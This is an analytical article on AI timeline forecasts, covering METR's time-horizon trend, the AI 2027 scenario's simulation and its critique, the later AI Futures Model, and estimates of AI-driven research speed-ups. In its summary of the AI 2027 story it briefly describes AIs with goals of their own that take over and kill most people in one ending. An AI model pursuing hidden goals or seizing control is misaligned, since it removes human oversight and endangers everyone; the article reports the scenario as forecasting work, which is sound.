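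Very long tasks may be collections of shorter ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra suspects that most software projects lasting many months are similar, and that a team could split them into pieces lasting a few weeks. If so, AI agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work could make progress on projects of any size by dividing them up. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, but it might work for a surprising number of projects. The time horizon would then stop being a useful limit well before it became infinite.

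### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs, because each comes with full instructions and a program scores the result. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so the trend may be faster than progress elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues tested for this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. This suggests that messiness delays progress but doesn't make the trend less steep, although even the messier tasks were scored automatically. In later work, METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result.

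How long a task takes depends heavily on how well the person knows the project. Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from METR's own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as its maintainers did. The AI did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. At those ratios, an eight-hour horizon corresponds to between half an hour and an hour and a half of a maintainer's work. METR therefore compares its horizons to what a new employee or a freelancer could do.

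METR's tasks also leave out interaction with other people, which most jobs involve. When METR announced the trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it noted that AI systems at the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled remote work, such as an executive assistant's.

An employer might also want an AI that succeeds far more than 80% of the time. If we extend the imaginary AI's curve, its 99% horizon is 18 seconds, compared with an hour at 50%. The 18 seconds is only a rough extrapolation, because METR can't measure reliability that high. To do so, it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, but it has evidence only for 50% and 80%.

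Outside software, METR found similar exponential trends in several fields but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across the economy to span several orders of magnitude. In some fields the measure works badly. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time people need for video-understanding tasks is a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed at them.

The November 2026 update tested judgement more directly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for forecasts of automated AI research, because research involves choosing what to work on as well as writing code. A model with a week-long horizon on checkable tasks may have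 a much shorter horizon on those choices, or no measurable horizon.

The AI Futures Project once called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought it had "huge weaknesses" for predicting when the automated coder would arrive, namely the unknown threshold and the disputed shape of the curve. They now combine it with two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers, and prefer the last. To their surprise, all three gave similar dates.

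## AI 2027: a story with a simulation behind it

On 3 April 2025, within weeks of METR's paper, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story about the near future. The AI Futures Project used METR's time-horizon trend in a simulation that accompanied the story. In the story, an imaginary American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) by the end of 2027.

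### The story and where its year came from

The story opens in 2025 with AI agents that can order takeaways and add up budgets but are too unreliable to catch on. Coding agents do better, and by early 2026 AI makes OpenBrain's software research 1.5 times as fast. In early 2027 AI comes close to automating all coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. A "superhuman coder" arrives in March. Each generation of AI then helps build the next, while evidence grows inside the company that the AIs have goals of their own. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

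The story has two endings. If the race continues, AIs end up running most of the world and kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If OpenBrain slows down, it switches to a safer way of building AI, and the United States keeps control of its systems. The authors thought the race ending was more likely.

The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's own forecast rather than from the simulation. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland explains that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the group started writing in 2024. Kokotajlo thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks, and developers had barely begun to train it for those. By the time the story was ready, his median had moved to 2028. According to a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, it was then too late to delay the whole plot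 by a year. The group still considered 2027 the single most likely year. Lifland says the group used its forecasts to space out some of the milestones, but mainly used the simulation to explain its reasoning.

### Two routes to a superhuman coder

The simulation comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which defines a superhuman coder as an AI agent that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the best engineer at a leading AI company. With 5% of its compute, the company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers.

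AI 2027's simpler method, "time-horizon extension", continues METR's trend until AI can do tasks as long as a superhuman coder would need to handle. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of about seven months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months since 2024.

Nobody knows how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of human work. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough on real work, but he raised the figure because METR's tasks come with unusually good feedback and METR didn't time the best programmers. The model then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast, and subtracts about one month because companies have better systems in house than they sell.

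Lifland put more trust in the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. He and Jurkovic estimated when AI would score 1.5, roughly what the best human achieves in eight hours. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made a third set of estimates. The table gives medians in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

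| What the AI must still learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large programs | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

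Lifland and Jurkovic had data for task length and cost, but mostly guessed the rest. One guess that matters a lot is how long AI will take to learn to work without feedback from ready-made tests. Jurkovic allows three months, and FutureSearch allows a year and a half.

Both methods then let AI speed up its own development. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute, and that AI speeds up only the algorithmic half. In Lifland's version, AI makes algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrives. Averaging that with the unchanged pace of compute makes overall progress by then nearly five times as fast as in 2024.

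With Lifland's settings, the time-horizon-extension model gave a median date of August 2027, and the benchmarks-and-gaps model gave December 2028. FutureSearch estimated larger gaps, which moved the second model's median to 2032.

### Why the superexponential curve reaches infinity in 45 months

Lifland put 45% of his probability on exponential growth in the time horizon, 45% on superexponential growth and 10% on growth that slows down. Jurkovic's split was 50, 40 and 10. In the superexponential case each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05 and the one after that 3.65. The total time for *n* doublings is a geometric series:

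4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 months

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, as they did in von Foerster's population curve. If the count starts in April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029. In general, the time until the horizon becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each successive doubling time shrinks, so it doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the threshold.

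The table shows how long each curve takes to rise from 15 minutes to each of three thresholds, before AI speeds up research. A year of work means 2,000 hours, as it does for Lifland and Jurkovic.

| Horizon required | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 trillion years | 53 | 238 months | 45 months |

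Lifland's threshold is about 80 times Jurkovic's. This puts their dates more than two years apart on the exponential curve, but less than eight months apart on the superexponential one. The superexponential dates therefore depend much less on the unknown threshold and more on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic didn't explain why they chose 10%. At 5%, reaching ten years would take 51 months, and at 15% it would take 28.

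### The fifteen-nanosecond test

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a detailed review of the simulation and its code, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Titotal argues that the simulation's structure has little justification and that nobody had properly checked it against past data.

One of titotal's examples comes from a Reddit user who cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035. The cut adds 36 doublings, which take 13 years on the exponential curve but delay Lifland's threshold by only eight months on the superexponential one, because its doubling times have a finite sum. The superexponential runs therefore kept the most likely date in mid-2026, while the exponential runs probably pushed the median back.

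In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a long reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The group accepts the mathematics but objects to changing the horizon without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. By that rule, a 15-nanosecond horizon would take about 16 years to double for the first time and about 160 years to become infinite.

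That answers the test well, but the sum is still finite. The date of infinity still depends on only two numbers, and only the doubling time was based on measurements. titotal thought it "crazy" that the simulation treated the 10% as certain. Lifland had already given it a range in a May 2025 update, which moved the median by only about a month. But a range centred near 10% can leave the median almost unchanged even if the true figure is very different.

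### What could justify the curve

Lifland and Jurkovic argued that people seem to find the step from one-month to two-month tasks easier than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, because these models learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. An amateur might get through a week-long project by copying code, but a year-long project needs experience.

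The AI Futures Project later expanded its argument, saying that long tasks depend on planning, splitting up the work and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another. Short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. Once AI can handle long projects, an improvement in planning could therefore extend the horizon a lot. The group also relies on METR's point that a sufficiently general AI would have an infinite horizon.

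These arguments make some acceleration plausible, but don't imply a constant 10%. On the original curve, AI would go from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks in 12 days, with no help from AI-assisted research. Lifland later tested his intuitions by estimating how hard different jumps are before working out what his answers implied for the curve. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied 30%. He acknowledges that his intuitions don't fit any curve with a constant percentage, but he found no better curve that was equally simple.

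The data didn't show which growth curve was right either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both matched about equally well. One was the superexponential curve, in which each doubling is 8.4% shorter than the last, and its time horizon became infinite by 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months for the same year. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible reason for ignoring some of the data. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away, or never. titotal endorsed none of them, and the AI Futures Project agreed with the exercise. The project now relies mostly on its conceptual arguments for acceleration, and thinks it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

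### The hindcast that exposed a bug

titotal also ran the research speed-up backwards. With median settings, the simulation implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster.

The mismatch came from a bug, as the AI Futures Project confirmed. Lifland had meant the code to raise the *gain* from using AI by equal proportions as research advanced. A speed of 1.1 means a gain of 0.1, and a speed of 8.5 means a gain of 7.5. Halfway between them, the research speed should have been

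1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

but the code applied the rule to the whole speed instead:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

The faulty rule eventually gives research speeds below 1 when run backwards, which makes no sense because 1 means research without AI. Fixing the rule moved the median for time-horizon extension back by about nine months.

After the fix, the superexponential version of the simulation also reproduces past time horizons much better than before, while the exponential version fits the earliest ones worse. The group attributes much of the improved fit to luck, because nobody had run this hindcast before publication. It also gives hindcasts limited weight because METR's oldest measurements use very different tasks from the recent ones. That is a fair reason not to demand a close fit, but a simple hindcast would still have revealed a nine-month error.

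### A fit nobody used and a graph from elsewhere

Benchmarks and gaps appeared to begin with a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. Lifland and Jurkovic used an S-shaped curve and assumed it would level off at a score of about 2. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve had already almost flattened out near the scores AI had then reached. The assumed ceiling is easier to defend, because human experts had already scored much higher than the estimated one, but the choice of ceiling turned out not to affect the forecast.

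The simulation did not use the fitted curve, which gave an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027 for when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench. Instead, each forecaster entered his own range. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the write-up listed the ranges. The AI Futures Project defends adjusting a fit by judgement, but it largely agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose and left it out of its next model.

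The graph on the story's website had a similar problem. It showed AI's time horizon rising steeply to 2027. Each doubling was supposed to be 15% easier than the last, but the simulation used 10%. Lifland meant to plot a real run of the simulation but ran out of time, so the group drew a simplified curve that would reach the superhuman coder at about the right date. The group later found that it had also coded this curve incorrectly. The plotted curve rose faster in 2025 than nearly all the simulated runs that matched the story.

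Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo both pointed out that new AI models had landed on this curve, though Kokotajlo added that it was too early to tell. The group thinks the mistake understated its case, because the same models would have been ahead of a typical run. This is correct, but titotal's complaint still stands, because readers who saw the new points fall on the line reasonably took them as support for the simulation, which had not produced the line.

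The group paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Correcting all the faults the two critics had found, along with some smaller ones, moved Lifland's median for time-horizon extension from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The largest change, 13 months, came from modelling diminishing returns to research more carefully. Lifland had already made that correction in the May update, with Johnson's help.

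### Whether a flawed model should guide decisions

Titotal objected most to people making life decisions because of the model. The critique recommends plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI and warns against actions that could badly backfire if a forecast is wrong.

The AI Futures Project replies that nobody can avoid forecasting. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is weighing several expensive years now against a career later, so the choice depends on when AGI might arrive. Even without giving a number, a person who ignores AGI is in effect assuming that it is far away, and one who avoids costly commitments because the future is uncertain is in effect assuming that it could be near. The group thinks a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

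A governance researcher made a similar case in *The practical value of flawed models*, despite accepting titotal's technical criticisms and having set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. The essay argues that most people react too little to AI, and that saving more or putting off buying a house does little harm if AGI comes late. In policy, the best plans for AGI within a few years and for AGI in 30 years may differ so much that no single plan works well for both.

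The case for hedging is persuasive, but it doesn't depend on the simulation. It needs only a substantial chance that AGI comes soon, and surveys or the views of people at AI companies could provide that estimate. A simulation is more useful if it can distinguish a 30% chance from a 55% one, but this one's estimate moved between those figures within eight months as people found its faults. A better argument for publishing the simulation is that it let people check the forecast. titotal could find the bug because the code was public, and a hindcast would have been impossible if the forecast had rested on intuition alone.

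In December 2025 the group added a note to the forecast acknowledging that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### How the 2025 predictions turned out

The story made many numerical predictions that its authors could check within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared them with what happened and found that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as in the story. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75% after a preliminary look at more data.

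They gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the story came out, and the story has leading AI companies worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached that figure in October. The rise took about six months instead of two or three, so by a simple calculation its pace was between a third and a half.

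Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions by category in several ways and got overall figures between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider this a worse guide.

Among the business predictions, the one for OpenAI's revenue did best, with actual revenue of about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Compute also grew mostly as predicted, although Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

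One of the worst misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software problems. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The estimated speed-up of AI research also fell well behind the forecast, mainly because the starting estimate was too high. That estimate was made before METR published a study that found AI slowing programmers down. The AI Futures Project explained in a comment that by late 2025 the speed-up was about what it had thought it was at the beginning of the year.

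Most of the story's descriptions were more accurate than its numbers. As in the story, assistants that book trips and order food struggled to find users, while coding agents spread quickly. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025. In the story, people gave such agents instructions through workplace chat programs, but few did so in practice.

In the story, the move from automated coding to superintelligence takes place over 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and research staff to delay it, and in February they gave an adjusted range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

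### A grade for the story or for the model?

The overall score mostly measures the story's accuracy. Revenue, valuations and SWE-bench scores play no part in the timelines simulation, so they don't test its equations. Of the measures that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded, the time horizon tests the simulation most directly, but the result depends on the curve used for comparison. AI's 80% horizon moved at 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against the faulty graph, and at 1.04 times when measured against a typical simulated run that matches the story's dates.

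The better grade supports the simulation's starting speed. Further evidence came in April 2026, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead revised their estimates of the current doubling time in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved to about 5.5 months, but after new measurements Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland lowered his to 4.5, the figure in the original model.

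Neither result tests the shape of the curve, which is the disputed part of the model. Without AI's effect on research, the exponential curve gives an 80% horizon of 70 minutes after ten months, and the superexponential curve gives 78 minutes. By the end of November 2026, the curves had reached 5.4 and 12 hours respectively. If the usual gap between 50% and 80% horizons holds, a model with a 50% horizon of about a work week has an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours, which falls between the two curves. The curves then separate quickly, and by the end of 2027 the exponential gives about a week of work and the superexponential about nine months.

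## The AI Futures Model and its revision of November 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the simulation behind *AI 2027* with a single model covering progress from today's coding agents to superintelligence. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the change moved the projected date for full automation of coding three to five years later. By November 2026 the group's forecasts had returned to 2027 because of an outside estimate of how fast one company was progressing. Under the new model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance.

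### Coding, research taste and feedback

The model has three stages, though the same equations apply throughout. The first stage starts from METR's time-horizon trend and ends when AI can replace a company's whole coding staff. The modeller guesses the time horizon an automated coder needs, and the model converts that into the effective compute required. Progress then speeds up if AI helps with research or if each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, and slows down if chips, money or recruits run short.

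The forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the horizon curve. With Kokotajlo's settings, the automated coder arrives in 2029 if doublings get easier and in 2034 if they don't. But if horizons keep doubling about every four months, roughly the pace since 2024, it arrives in 2030 even if doublings don't get easier.

The second stage covers what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A company with an automated coder can program any experiment quickly, but people still have to decide which ones should get the compute. The stage, which ends with the superhuman AI researcher, is short if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, or if its taste improves quickly as effective compute grows.

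In the third stage, AI does all the research, so each improvement in AI helps produce the next. Faster coding helps less and less because the company has limited compute for experiments, and most further gains have to come from choosing better experiments. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months, while in others the process stalls until the company gets more compute.

### Why the new model gave later dates

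With every parameter set to Lifland's median, the old time-horizon method gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model gave December 2031, about five years later than the superexponential date. The group breaks down that five-year gap as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year |
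| Less help from AI before full coding automation | about 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included as an input | about 1 year |

Only about seven months of this came from AI's 80% time horizon growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. The group says improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

The two-year delay has two causes. First, in the old simulation, if AI doubled the speed of research and stayed that helpful, software would improve twice as fast forever. This leaves out diminishing returns, which arise because researchers find the easy improvements first. Second, the simulation overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the years before the superhuman coder. Half of that overestimate came from the bug that titotal's criticism exposed, and half from an optimistic choice about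 how the speed-up would grow between the present and the superhuman coder.

Lifland kept his own date later than the model's, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo felt strongly that the automated coder was less than five years away, but he mostly went with the model because he thought his intuitions were probably wrong.

### The arithmetic of feedback

Whether AI research accelerates in the third stage depends largely on *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when researchers double the total effort ever put into it. To double efficiency once, they must multiply total effort by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before.

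Now suppose that AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, and they get through the work twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling compared with the last:

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes four months.

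| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 5 days | 1.1 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.4 months | 2.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 19 months | 8.2 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.8 years | 18 years |

In the takeoff model that accompanied *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an *r* of about 2. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last if only research taste is improving, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8. These values of *r* are approximate because the doublings in both models are of the speed-up that AI gives to research, which is slightly different from efficiency. Still, 38% of the new model's runs accelerate, and 17% do so at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

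The formula also overstates how much AI speeds up research. Twice as many researchers rarely do twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for the same chips. If having twice as many multiplies research speed by only the square root of two, the exponent becomes 1/*r* − 1/2. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling then takes 26% longer than the last, instead of 11% less time, and progress accelerates only if *r* exceeds 2.

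### How little anyone knows about *r*

The AI Futures Project derived the value of *r* in *AI 2027* by working backwards from a guess at how long human researchers would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. It now describes that estimate as crude.

The new model replaces *r* with three quantities: how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Most of the change since *AI 2027* comes from the second. The group estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. That is better than working backwards from a guess, but AI could improve at choosing experiments much faster or slower than it did at those other skills.

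In a study of software intelligence explosions, Davidson and Houlden instead relied mainly on how much less compute AI needs each year for the same performance. This measures gains in efficiency, which let a company run more copies of the same AI researcher, but not gains in capability, which give it a better researcher for the same compute. A thousand mediocre researchers may never think of the experiment that one excellent researcher would try first, so Davidson and Houlden raised their estimate to allow for this. The AI Futures Project prefers to model research taste directly because it expects taste to drive most of any explosion.

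The group says that data support only some of the parameter values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". But readers can easily mistake the finding that 38% of runs accelerate for a measurement. titotal complained that the structure of the 2025 simulation had little justification, and this is still true of the third stage. Kokotajlo himself had little trust in the timelines half of the model and even less in the takeoff half.

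### Earlier medians in April and August

The group's medians for the automated coder moved earlier twice before November.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision mainly reflected new time-horizon measurements. Kokotajlo and colleagues say Claude Opus 4.6 also contributed, because it impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the exponential date forward by about six months.

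In August the group added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simple version that Lifland and colleagues describe, uplift minus one, or the gain, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, assumed that the gain doubles every five months, and expected an automated coder at an uplift of 20. The gain would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

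The threshold matters much less here than it does for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value in the full model, adds less than four months. The starting uplift is the weakest part of the estimate. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives a date of spring 2029, and 4 gives September 2027.

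The medians also leave out how unsure the forecasters were. In August Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

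The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

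Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could explain the data as steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation hard to sustain.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check this guess, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it removed information that could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

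The AI Futures Project needed to know how much of the speed-up AI had caused. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7, which puts the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. In August, less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

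Ryan Greenblatt also underestimated the speed-up from AI. He had expected 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, who thought people should have seen the higher figure coming. Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. But the size of the surprise depends on METR's central estimate. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up from AI of 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range.

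### Why doubling progress takes so much help

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling the speed of researchers. AI improves through both software and training compute. If the two contribute equally and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall pace, since (1 + 3) / 2 = 2.

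Software research in turn needs both labour and experiments. The simplest assumption is that the two matter equally:

speed of software research = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on trend, tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. Under a range of assumptions, Cotra gets a speed-up of four to nine times. She then raises it to perhaps ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12.

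### New dates from one surprise

In November the group switched from forecasting the automated coder to forecasting the superhuman AI researcher. All of its forecasters now expect one in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Since a superhuman AI researcher would also have to code, Lifland's median for the automated coder must have moved at least two years earlier in the space of three months. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

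Lifland and colleagues used several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace at which research taste improves | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
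| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so they could easily underestimate the pace of progress. But their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because they rely heavily on evidence from a single company, and two of them use its staff's reports of their own productivity.

For the last method, the group kept its existing model but discarded every simulated run that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining runs have parameter values that make automation unusually powerful. In the median run, AI had already matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because runs that reached 1.7 in November without that requirement had typically been growing faster.

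Filtering the runs is the right way to learn from a surprise if the model's structure is sound. But a result this unlikely under the model is also evidence that the structure is wrong, and filtering can't fix that because every run shares the same structure. The group considered both new parameter values and changes to the model as explanations for its error, but reached no strong conclusions. It published quickly because it thought the matter was urgent, and said the modelling might contain mistakes, though probably none that would overturn its main findings.

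February 2027 is the least trustworthy date in the table because it comes from an unusual case of a model whose previous forecast had been badly wrong. The simple extrapolations are a better guide. The first makes a fairly strong case for taking 2027 seriously, because it assumes only that Anthropic's recent pace is real and will continue. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year.

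### More experiments, or a late start?

The economic objection to the 1.7 figure is that Anthropic may have achieved part of the speed-up by spending more on compute. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause but did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings earlier in the month, now argues that a company should give its researchers more compute when they become more productive, so it would be strange if Anthropic hadn't.

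Under Cotra's formula, labour and experiment compute together have to supply a ninefold increase. If experiment compute grew to twice its trend level, labour would have to supply only a 4.5-fold increase, and if it grew to three times that level, only a threefold increase. AI would still be speeding up research considerably, but by much less than staff report. Tadepalli expects the two causes to be about equally important. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because the public evidence doesn't establish how much compute went into experiments.

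Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI. The figure fits a rule in which output grows with the square root of headcount, so a sevenfold speedup is equivalent to having 49 times as many researchers. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, frontier AI makes researchers about 1.3 times (1 / √0.6) as fast as they would be with GPT-5.2, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

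This is good evidence that people exaggerate when asked for a multiple. But it probably understates the total effect of AI, because the researchers compared frontier AI with an older model that was itself useful, rather than with no AI. Tadepalli accepts that the true effect is somewhat larger than 10–12%.

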